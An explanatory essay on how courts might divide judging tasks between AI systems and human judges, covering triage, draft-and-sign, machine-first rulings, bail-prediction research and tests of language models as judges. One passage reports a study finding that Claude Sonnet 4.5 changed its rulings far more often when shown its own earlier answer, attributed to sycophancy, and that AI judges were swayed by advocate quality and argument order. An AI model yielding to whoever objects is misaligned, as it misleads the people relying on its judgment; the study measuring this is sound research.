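# Dividing the work of judging between AI and human judges

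## The tasks in a court case and the ways to divide them

For most of the history of courts, tribunals and arbitration, people did all the work of deciding disputes, but software now does some of it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares three countries: Brazil, where courts build their own AI systems to cope with one of the world's highest litigation rates; China, where software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments; and the United States, where courts mostly run local experiments. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reviews practice abroad and finds no model in which AI replaces human judges. The practical question is which parts of a case a machine should do and when a person should step in.

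An *arrangement* is a fixed division of the tasks in a case between a machine and a human decision-maker. "Machine" covers a wide range of software, some of which follows fixed rules, like the system behind a speed camera. Ferrari and colleagues divide the AI that courts use into predictive AI, which classifies cases and estimates outcomes from past data, and generative AI, which writes text such as a summary or a draft ruling.

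### One disputed invoice

A builder agrees to replace a roof for $10,000. Halfway through he finds rotten beams, replaces them, and sends a bill for $12,000. The homeowner refuses to pay anything, and the builder sues. She says she never agreed to the extra $2,000 and that the new roof leaks. Another roofer has offered to fix the leak for $1,500.

The court's work starts with intake, when staff check that the builder has filled in the form, paid the fee and sent the homeowner the papers. Somebody then decides whether this is a small claim, whether it needs a hearing or only documents, and which judge gets it. *Triage* means sorting cases by urgency, difficulty or type before anyone decides them, and sending each to a track or decision-maker. Ferrari and colleagues list the triage of urgent cases among the core functions of a judge but put the routing of cases under court management. Both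 classifications have some merit, because routing is clerical work, but a homeowner who gets no hearing may lose a point that she could have made in person.

Next the judge finds the facts, such as whether the homeowner's text, "fine, do it", meant that she agreed to the new beams, and whether the builder's work caused the leak. Then the judge applies the law. The contract requires changes to be in writing, so the judge must decide whether a text message counts. The judge then decides the remedy, which is what the court orders. If the message counts and the leak is the builder's fault, the homeowner owes $12,000 less $1,500, which is $10,500. The judge also gives reasons, so that the loser can see why she lost and another judge can check the work.

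These tasks overlap. Even a machine that only summarizes the file helps find the facts, because it selects what the judge reads. If the summary leaves out the text message, the party relying on it will probably lose the $2,000.

The last task is review. The court that hears a case first is the court of *first instance*. An *appeal* asks a higher court to change that court's ruling, and the *standard of review* sets how wrong the ruling must seem before the higher court may change it. Under *fresh review* ("de novo"), the reviewer decides the matter anew and gives the first decision no weight. Under *deferential review*, the reviewer leaves the first decision standing unless it contains a serious or clear error. Say the appeal judge would have taken off $1,800 for the leak instead of $1,500. She would change the figure on fresh review but leave it alone on deferential review, since $1,500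 was reasonable. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025), one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, describes the usual position that an appeal does not succeed merely because the appeal court would have seen the facts differently.

### Three questions that define an arrangement

Other writers have sorted these systems by how much the machine does. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, distinguishes AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, divides the decisions of government agencies into human, automated and hybrid. The hybrid category is too broad, because it would include both a judge who studies the whole file and then glances at a machine's estimate and a judge who reads only the machine's draft.

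Three questions separate these cases better:

1. Whose output takes effect if nobody acts? (the default)
2. What brings the human in: every case, a party's objection, or a flag that the machine raises? (the trigger)
3. What has the human seen before forming a view? (the exposure)

If the machine's ruling takes effect by default, the type of arrangement depends on the trigger, which is what brings in a human. A *machine-first decision* is a ruling by a machine that takes effect unless a party challenges it before a human. If nothing can bring in a human, the machine decides alone.

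If the machine's ruling does not take effect by itself, a human has to decide every case, and the remaining arrangements differ in how much the human is exposed to the machine's view of the case. In *draft-and-sign*, the machine writes a proposed ruling that has no effect until a human adopts it, so the human usually starts from the machine's answer. A *second opinion* is a machine's separate assessment of a case that a human decides or has decided, used to prompt another look. The two assessments are most independent when the human reaches a view before seeing the machine's. In triage, the human may see nothing from the machine on the merits, perhaps only a label such as "simple" or "urgent".

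Exposure matters because a first suggested answer tends to pull later judgments toward it (*anchoring*), and because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (*automation bias*).

| Arrangement | What takes effect if nobody acts | What brings a human in | What the human has seen first | The builder's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | Nothing | Every case | The file | A judge reads the papers and rules |
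| Triage | The machine's sorting, but no ruling | Every case, on the track the machine chose | The file, perhaps with the machine's label | Software picks the small-claims track; a judge rules |
| Second opinion | The human's ruling, once made | Every case, and again if the machine raises a flag | Ideally the file alone | A judge awards $12,000; software points to the leak; the judge looks again |
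| Draft-and-sign | Nothing | Every case | The machine's draft, with or without the file | Software drafts an order for $10,500; a judge changes or signs it |
| Machine-first decision | The machine's ruling | A party's challenge | The machine's ruling and the objection to it | Software orders $10,500; a judge looks only if someone challenges it |
| Machine-only | The machine's ruling, for good | Nothing | Nothing | Software orders $10,500 and the matter ends |

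The bottom row is nearly empty in practice, even outside the courts. Ferrari Zumbini surveyed national systems and found none that exempts a machine's decision from review by a court. She classes a speed-camera fine as fully automated, but by the three questions it is a machine-first decision, because the driver can take it to a human. She reports that in Austria a person can stop the automated procedure and ask for a human even before a decision is made, though the machine still decides if nobody objects.

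Courts have less room than agencies to hand decisions to AI. Vos points out that someone unhappy with an agency's decision can go to court, while judicial decisions are "the end of the road". If a court of last resort used only machines, people would have no human to complain to about its decisions.

A court can also use several arrangements at once. According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*, the Chinese system drafts decisions in simple cases and detects procedural errors in judges' decisions, so it combines draft-and-sign with a second opinion. Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Robot Judges?* mentions a scholarly proposal to have AI sort cases into easy and hard, then decide the easy ones, subject to appeal. This would combine triage with machine-first decisions, so a sorting mistake could assign a case to the wrong decision-maker.

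### Hard cases

If a judge opens the machine's draft in the builder's case, scrolls to the end and signs within a minute, this is still draft-and-sign. The draft had no force until she signed it, and she came into the case without anyone having to object. But she may not have judged anything. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that, according to the New York courts' advisory committee on AI, a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

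Signing within a minute proves little by itself, though. Schlegel's *The Order of Work* describes a workflow in which the drafting tools stay locked until the judge has reviewed the record and set a direction. A judge who works that way could sign in a minute because she decided the case the day before. So the rule that gives the text its force determines the name of the arrangement, while the quality of the human's review needs separate evidence, such as what judges open, how long they spend and how often they *override*, meaning depart from what the machine proposed. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, assumes a judge who reviews each output and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it, but a judge who signs in a minute may do none of this on the merits.

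An outsider will struggle to prove that a decision-maker handed the judging to AI. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a losing claimant alleged that an arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. As evidence, he cited how soon the 29-page award came after the final briefs, and its use of facts that nobody had presented at the hearing. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction and did not rule on the AI allegation.

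The homeowner could be worse off if a judge signs an AI's ruling without reading it than if the AI openly decides first. An appeal court will treat the signed text as a judge's ruling and may defer to findings of fact that no judge made. If the AI openly decided first and she could object and get a fresh review, a human would at least look at her case. Vos asks whether the law should allow humans "simply to endorse the AI's advice" at all, and he doubts that checking every case would be affordable.

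Under another arrangement, a proposed ruling becomes final if no party objects. Konik (2017), in *Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts*, notes that the state's courts have issued a human version, called tentative rulings, for decades. These show the parties how the court is inclined to rule before a hearing on a motion (a request for an order while the case is under way). *Rule 3.1308. Tentative rulings*, in the California Rules of Court (2026), permits two main versions. In one, the court releases the ruling by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing, and it becomes the court's ruling unless the court has asked for argument or a party gives notice by 4 p.m. that it will appear. A party may therefore have as little as an hour to give notice. In the other, the ruling is not final until the hearing, even if no party gives notice.

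Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, a piece for trial lawyers, says that generative AI can already draft these rulings. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that California judges are testing an AI assistant. If a machine writes the tentative ruling and a judge reads and adopts it before the court releases it, this is draft-and-sign with a deadline added. If the court releases the text unread under the 4 p.m. rule and the parties stay silent, the text becomes the ruling, and the decision is machine-first even though it was labeled "tentative". Under the other version, releasing the same unread text is still draft-and-sign, because a judge has to rule at the hearing. Schwartz (2026), in *The agentic referee*, proposes a scheme close to the machine-first version,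 in which the parties consent to an AI proposal and a judge decides only what they contest.

Silence is weak evidence that a party agrees. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Tentative rulings* warns people without lawyers that if they do not contact the court, it can cancel the hearing and they may find out only when they arrive. Treating silence as agreement works well between two law firms, but it can take away an unrepresented homeowner's only chance to speak.

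The third case is hard to classify because the product is called an "AI arbitrator" but a human issues the ruling. In *arbitration*, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle their dispute with a ruling called an award. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm sell the AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, so the builder and the homeowner might qualify if both opted in. The AAA-ICDR (2025) announcement states that a human arbitrator revises the outcome if needed, confirms it and issues the award. This is draft-and-sign, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *The AI Arbitrator*, agrees that the product is "not a robot judge". The human's approval matters more here than in court, because an award is harder to change. According to Mondaq, several of the association's rules let an arbitrator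 correct clerical or computational errors after the award but not decide the merits again. A party who thinks that AI distorted the result may therefore have little recourse except asking a court to set the award aside.

### Error, delay and accountability

An *error* is a ruling that the evidence and the law do not support. Two judges can rule differently without either making an error. Vos stresses that judicial decisions do not always have a single right answer, and that machines can give equally compelling reasons for opposite results. If one judge takes off $1,200 for the leak and another takes off $1,800, the evidence and the law may support both rulings. A judge who overlooks the text message and refuses the builder his $2,000 has made an error.

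Errors can be *scattered* or *systematic*. Scattered errors vary from one decision-maker or day to another and have no consistent direction, as when a tired judge misses a message. A systematic error is the same mistake repeated in every case of a kind. If a court's software never counts a text message as writing, although the law requires it to, every builder who relies on a text message loses.

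Court records show errors only indirectly, through the *appeal rate* (the share of decisions that a party challenges) and the *reversal rate* (the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes). If parties challenge 50 of 1,000 rulings and the reviewer changes 10, the appeal rate is 5% and the reversal rate is 20%, but nobody knows how many of the other 950 rulings were wrong. The reversal rate also falls when reviewers defer more to the original decision, even if the rulings are no better.

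*Delay* is the time from the day the builder files his claim to the day a ruling ends the dispute, including any appeal. Much of that time can be spent waiting in a queue. In the California civil department where Schwartz recently sat, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away. An AI that drafts in seconds shortens that wait only if drafting is what holds the judge up. A fast first ruling also does little for the builder if the homeowner's challenge then has to wait in the same queue.

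*Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for the ruling. It has four parts, some of which can be present without the others: a person whose name is on the decision, reasons that the loser can attack, someone with the power to change the result, and consequences for a decision-maker who does the job badly. Tom's Hardware, in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, reports that an American federal court upheld a judge's immunity from suit despite that allegation. Such immunity blocks a claim for damages against the judge, but the loser can still appeal, which can correct the result without any consequences for the judge.

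## How machines and human judges go wrong

Judges and machines both make random errors and systematic ones, and a safeguard that works against one kind may not work against the other. If a tired judge overlooks a builder's text message, a second judge who reads the file will probably find it, because the two judges' lapses are unrelated. Software that never counts a text message as writing will repeat the mistake if the court runs it again. A rival company's software might make the same mistake if both companies trained their models on the same judgments.

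Systematic errors have one advantage over errors caused by tiredness, which is that a single correction to the software fixes every later case. But someone has to notice the error first. Each builder sees only his own ruling, and people tend to take consistent rulings as a sign of quality. The correction also doesn't help builders who have already lost, unless the court reopens their cases.

How well a court can catch errors depends on how it divides the work. A second opinion works well against a judge's scattered errors, provided the machine and the judge do not tend to miss the same things. In draft-and-sign, the machine's systematic error reaches the judge in every file, so the court relies on her to notice it every time. Under a machine-first arrangement, the error stands against everyone who fails to object, although a judge who hears six similar objections in a month may spot the pattern.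 Systematic errors are probably hardest to notice under triage, because a builder whose case the software sends down the wrong track never sees the ruling he would have had on the right one. When human judges do all the work, appeals can correct scattered errors but not mistakes that the appeal judges make too.

### Human judges

The best evidence that judges disagree comes from courts that assign cases at random, because each judge then gets a similar mix. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging in criminal justice, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation among judges despite random assignment. If, for example, one judge grants 60% of claims and another grants 20%, they would decide at least 40 of every 100 claims differently.

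This does not prove that either judge makes errors, though the claimant's fate still depends on which judge she happened to get. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out about bail, a strict judge and a lenient judge may prefer different mistakes. The strict one would rather jail some harmless people than release a dangerous person.

Other patterns in human judging are harder to defend as differences in values. Researchers gave hypothetical cases to jurors and professional judges and found anchoring as well as hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows that it happened. Studies of real decisions suggest that after a run of decisions one way, some judges are more likely to decide the next case the other way.

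Anchoring can produce either kind of error. A judge's awards scatter if the first number she sees comes from a random source, and lean toward one side if it always comes from that side. In the builder's case the first number is his bill for $12,000, and in most claims for money it will also come from the claimant. An appeal judge who reads the same bill first may lean the same way.

Judges also seem to use fewer considerations than they write down. US federal courts claim to weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but Beebe's 2006 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, found that only two appeared to matter. In an experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Simple rules can work well, so the decisions may still have been right. But these findings mean that a judge's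 written reasons are an unreliable guide to why she decided as she did, which makes her errors harder to trace.

### What the bail research found

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. Bail suits research on error because researchers can check predictions against whether released defendants come back to court. But nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back if the judge had released him.

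Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around this, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. The court in their data assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of defendants whom only the lenient judges released therefore gives some idea of what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers ran their simulation under several assumptions. They also chose a setting in which the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so judges could not lawfully pursue another aim, such as punishment.

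The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict each defendant's risk and compared its choices with the judges'. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In a simulation, following the model could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

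The judges' errors were partly systematic. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. But a second model, trained to imitate the judges, did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. Such a model learns what judges usually do with a certain type of defendant and leaves out whatever influenced one judge on one day. Its success suggests that the judges lost more accuracy through scattered errors than they gained from seeing the defendant in person.

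These results are from a simulation, and later work complicates them. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Results improved when a model's decisions replaced those judges' mistaken ones, but whether a court should replace every decision depended on how one weighs the harms of jail against the harms of crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool used in American courts, and found that its recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and called for cash bail more often than necessary.

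Differences between the tools may explain the contrast. Kleinberg and colleagues built a sophisticated model for their research, while most courts use simple point scores. One review of six such pretrial tools found that their predictions rated between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools' makers also usually measure reoffending by rearrest or conviction, because there is no record of crimes the police never learn about. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous in the data than they are, and a tool fitted to those data will repeat the mistake for every defendant who lives there.

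So a good model can probably predict who will miss a court date better than judges can, but this doesn't show that a machine can decide whether the builder caused the leak.

### Language models in the judge's seat

Tests of language models come closer to that kind of work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The four versions of the case differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. A judge who strictly follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant seems.

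GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, as were law students who had taken part in the same experiment. The federal judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o's willingness to follow precedent makes it a better or worse judge. They observe that it behaved like the students, whom most people would not consider qualified to judge. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems, because students lack many things that judges have, and their willingness to follow precedent may not be what makes them unqualified.

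Posner and Saran later repeated a second experiment, by Klerman and Spamann, and published the result as *Silicon Formalism*. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the set-up, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The researchers changed where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a *rule* (for example, apply the law of the place of the accident) or a *standard* (for example, apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute). GPT-5, a model from August 2025, gave the legally correct answer every time, but the 61 federal judges in the comparison did not. Their results were inconsistent, and they sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on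 a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

A perfect score is impressive, but it comes from variations on one short problem whose answer the researchers knew in advance. The facts were also given, so no model had to work out which of two witnesses to believe or find a text message among 200 pages of photographs and invoices. Perfect consistency helps only if the model interprets the law correctly, because a model that misinterpreted the legal test could have been just as consistent while being wrong throughout.

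In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose harder questions to see how much a model's ruling depends on the advocate. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Then 20 AI judge set-ups, mostly late-2025 models given different amounts of time to reason, read the facts and one argument from each side and named a winner.

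Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case. If a judge looked only at the merits, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from half with a simple formula:

*persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n*

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two advocates' wins against each other, and *n* is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. Zero means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

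All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some degree. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis then ran two more tests. In the first, they reversed the order in which the judge read the parties' arguments, which should make no legal difference. In the second, they asked each judge for a ruling without any arguments, then asked again with an argument only for the side it had ruled against. The table shows five of the set-ups, with win rates calculated from the persuadability scores.

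| AI judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

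Swapping the arguments changed GPT-5 nano's answer more often than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. It probably looks like the most independent judge in the first column because it could not tell which argument was better, and so resisted the better advocate. The larger commercial models held their position in all three tests more often, which suggests that they had formed a view of the case.

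The order test also showed both kinds of error. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favored one position. Three of them favored the party they read first, and five favored the party they read second. The changes in the other 12 judges' answers did not clearly favor either position. A court could partly correct for this preference for one position by asking the model twice, once in each order, and sending the case to a human if the answers differ.

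Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more easily swayed when the conversation included its own earlier answer. It changed its ruling 55% of the time after reading the opposing argument, compared with 11% when it read the argument without that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A court that shows the parties an AI's tentative ruling, and then has the same AI consider their objections, could therefore reward whichever party complains.

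Nobody gave the same 15 cases and arguments to human judges, so these figures do not show that AI is more persuadable than people. Good lawyers presumably sway human judges too, since clients pay for them. Some of the persuasion was also legitimate, because the content of the arguments made some difference. When two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, the copy that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin.

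In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle said that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the greater the advantage for those who can afford the best advocates. In disputes where the builder has a lawyer and the homeowner writes her own defense, a persuadable judge will repeatedly lean toward the builder. Errors that look random across all disputes may therefore consistently disadvantage people without lawyers.

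### What counts as an error

No later event will show whether a text message counts as writing, so researchers need another way to tell whether the ruling in the builder's trial was wrong. The first difficulty is that the law often leaves judges a choice. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done. But they concede that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable decisions. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

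Software can also consistently favor one side within its discretion, which a count of its errors won't show. If the evidence supports any deduction for the leak between $1,200 and $1,800, software that always deducts $1,200 never makes an error, but it favors builders over homeowners in every case. In effect, the court has adopted a policy of favoring builders, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

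One common measure of a machine's performance is how often it agrees with past judges. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave the model the court's own account of the facts and the relevant national law, then had it predict whether the court had found a violation. It agreed with the court in 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on which of three prompts was used. The court had found a violation in 77% of those cases, so answering "violation" every time would have done as well as two of the prompts and one case worse than the third.

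*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) describes a similar problem with four 2025 models that predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions. The models got some things surprisingly right, but the usual measures overstated their performance.

Even high agreement with judges shows only that the machine does what they did. A bail model that perfectly copied the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data would also copy the excessive weight they gave to the current charge. The law review article *observing the effects of automating the judicial system with behavioral equivalence* raises a broader objection, questioning the assumption that only outcomes and their justifications matter when a machine replaces a judge.

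Reversal on appeal measures whether a higher court disagreed, and only in cases that somebody challenged. If three appeal judges vote two to one to overturn a ruling, the statistics count the ruling as the trial judge's mistake, although one of the three thought she was right. In all 15 cases that Suttle and Lillis used, experienced judges disagreed like this.

Experts grade the reasoning, and good reasoning can lead to a result that the court rejected. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students compare GPT-5.4's analysis with the court's. When the prompt set out the proper legal steps, the average thoroughness score the students gave rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, while the number of correct predictions fell by one. A court that cares about explaining its rulings might prefer the better reasoning. But a model can produce plausible legal arguments that did not drive its decision,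 as Posner warns, much as the judges in the trademark cases listed factors they did not use.

Human graders disagree too. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. Machine graders are cheap and consistent, but their ratings can differ from people's. Raina and colleagues tried three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that their ratings were consistent but matched the students' only weakly. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore poor evidence that they are right, since they may share a systematic error.

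A court can detect some errors in its own cases without asking an expert who should have won. If swapping the order of the arguments changes the winner, something irrelevant affected at least one of the two rulings. The court can run the same test by swapping the parties' names, or by swapping a polished version of an argument for a clumsy one. These tests miss any error that stays the same in every version, so software that never counts a text message as writing would pass them all.

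## Machines that sort and route cases

Triage gives a machine the smallest formal role of all the arrangements. But courts and agencies use the word "triage" for four different jobs, and a mistake does more damage in some than in others.

| Job | What the machine chooses | The builder's invoice | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Which case a judge takes next | The builder waits behind an eviction | His ruling comes late |
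| Assigning a track | Which procedure applies | Documents only, no hearing | The homeowner never explains the leak in person |
| Screening | Whether a case that needs permission may proceed | The homeowner asks to appeal | Her case ends before anyone hears the appeal |
| Choosing the machine's cases | Whether a machine or a judge decides first | Software orders $10,500 | Software rules on a case that it cannot handle |

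A court can often repair a mistake in how cases are queued, because the judge who eventually opens the file can still rule correctly, but a screening mistake may be permanent. Courts already use software for the first three jobs. The fourth requires a machine that decides cases, so it is mostly theoretical in courts.

### When to pass a case to a judge

Suppose a court lets software rule on unpaid invoices. The software gives each ruling a *confidence score*, its estimate of the chance that the ruling is correct. The software decides cases that score above a *threshold* set by the court, and a judge decides the rest.

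The right confidence threshold depends on what mistakes and judges cost. Suppose a wrong ruling does $2,000 of harm and a judge's time costs $150 per case. If judges never made mistakes, the machine should decide only when its expected harm is below $150. That means its chance of error must be below 7.5%, so the threshold is 92.5%.

But judges make mistakes too. If a judge would get 4% of these cases wrong, giving her a case costs $150 plus 4% of $2,000, or $230. The machine can then be wrong up to 11.5% of the time before the judge becomes the better choice, and the threshold falls to 88.5%. In general, the machine should decide when

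*p > 1 − q − T/E*

where *p* is the machine's chance of being right, *q* is the judge's chance of being wrong, *T* is the cost of her time and *E* is the cost of a wrong ruling. For an eviction, where a mistake might do $20,000 of harm, the same judge and the same software give a threshold of about 95%.

A court that thinks mainly about its own budget will tend to set *E* too low and give the machine too many cases, because the court pays for the judge's time but the losing party bears the harm of a wrong ruling.

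The threshold also works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that the software is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 90%. Suppose 200 cases have an average score of 93%. If the software decides them all, the court expects 14 wrong rulings, which cost $28,000, while giving them all to the judge would cost $46,000. But if the software is overconfident and gets only 80% of them right, it makes 40 wrong rulings, which cost $80,000. Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks were often overconfident, and that a simple adjustment to the scores fixed much of the problem. But the adjustment requires cases with known answers, and courts have few of those.

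An average can also hide a high error rate in some cases. Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases where both parties have lawyers and in 70% of the rest. If both sides have lawyers in four-fifths of cases, the software is right 90% of the time overall, and a confidence score of 90% for every case looks calibrated. But a wrong ruling is six times as likely when at least one party has no lawyer. Software that wrongly refuses to count text messages as writing may also give those rulings high confidence scores, and the threshold would then send the builders who relied on text messages to the machine. The best check is probably to give a judge a random sample of the high-scoring cases without showing her the machine's rulings.

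### Learning to defer

The formula uses one error rate for the judge, but she is better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed training a model to account for this and called the idea *learning to defer*. The model learns from the person's past mistakes as well as its own, and hands over the cases where the person is likely to do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a way to train a model to predict and to defer at the same time, and proved that the method leads to the best split of cases if there is enough data.

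Suppose the software is 85% sure of its ruling in two cases. One depends on what a text message meant, and judges get 2% of such cases wrong. The other depends on adding up a bill with 300 items, and judges get 15% of those wrong. With the costs above, the software would need to be 90.5% sure to decide the first case and 77.5% sure to decide the second, so the judge should take the text message and the software should take the bill.

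Madras and colleagues also found that such a system could improve accuracy or fairness even when the human decision-maker was inconsistent or biased, because the model can learn when not to defer. But a court would need to know how often its judges are wrong in each kind of case, and appeal records don't show that. A judge's error rate may also change once the system is running. If the software takes all the easy invoices, she spends her day on hard ones and may make more mistakes than she did when the data were collected.

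### Machines that can only say yes

A court or agency that distrusts its software can use *one-sided routing*, which lets the software grant requests but not refuse them. Any request it doesn't grant goes to a person.

The US Social Security Administration began using a statistical model to route disability claims with a pilot in New England in 2006. The model selects applicants who very likely qualify and whose medical records are easy to get, and an examiner at a state agency decides those claims first. An examiner who cannot fully approve a claim returns it to the ordinary process, so no claim is refused on the fast track. The agency reported in 2007 that examiners had decided 97% of the selected claims within 21 days and had taken 11 days on average.

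The model was designed to pick easy claims, so examiners might have decided many of them quickly anyway. The figures also leave out people the model should have picked but didn't. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer records, so she is less likely to be fast-tracked even if she is just as sick.

Canada's immigration department lets software make part of the decision on visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. For the most routine applications, the software approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks for other obstacles, such as a criminal record. Officers assess the other applications themselves, and the software cannot refuse anyone. The department said it assessed eligibility 87% faster in routine cases. Assessing eligibility is one step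 of the process, so the total wait may have fallen by much less.

One-sided routing protects these applicants because the government, as the other party, bears the loss from a wrong approval. In the builder's case, it leaves either the homeowner or the builder unprotected. If the software may grant claims but not refuse them, it can order the homeowner to pay $12,000 before any judge has looked at the leak, and if it may only refuse them, the builder can lose without a judge.

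It can still work for parts of a lawsuit. If the court waives the builder's filing fee at his request, only the court loses money. If the homeowner admits that she owes $8,500, the original price less the repair, software could order her to pay it and leave the disputed $3,500 to a judge, since neither of them would lose anything in dispute.

Permission to appeal falls in between. Granting it makes the winner of the first case spend time and money on an appeal she can still win, while refusing it ends the case. A cautious court would therefore let software grant permission but not refuse it.

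### Requests to appeal in Michigan

The Michigan Supreme Court handles such requests the other way round. According to the court's undated guide to its procedures, a staff lawyer called a commissioner studies each request and writes a report that sets out the facts, the arguments and the lower courts' decisions, and recommends an order. Most recommended orders take effect automatically unless one of the seven Justices objects by a monthly deadline.

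The commissioners report on about 200 requests a month. The Justices discuss roughly a third of these in conference, and the court settles the other 130 or so without discussion. A recommendation to grant permission goes to conference, so the automatic orders are presumably mostly refusals. The procedure makes refusing easier than granting, which is understandable for a court that can hear only a small share of the cases people bring to it. A single Justice can stop any order, but the commissioners' reports still matter a lot.

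The court began using AI software from a company called Learned Hand in summer 2025 to review requests to appeal, in both civil and criminal cases, according to a court spokesman cited in Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. (Other courts are testing the same software mainly to write research memos and draft rulings.) In a press release about the contract, Learned Hand (2025) stated that users in a pilot had compared the software's output with the court's own work on past cases, but gave no figures. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results as of May 2026, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

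As with the predictions in the free-speech cases, a high rate of agreement with past orders would be weak evidence that the software works well if the court gives the same answer most of the time. It would be more useful to count the requests that the Justices granted but the software would have recommended refusing.

The danger is greatest if a commissioner relies on the software's summary and the summary leaves something out. The Justices have the request and the lower court's record, so one of them could notice the omission, but a Justice who sees nothing odd in the commissioner's report has little reason to check them. The losing party has 21 days to ask the court to reconsider, and the court gives that motion to a different commissioner. This is a good safeguard against one commissioner's lapse, but it is weaker if both commissioners start from the same software's summary.

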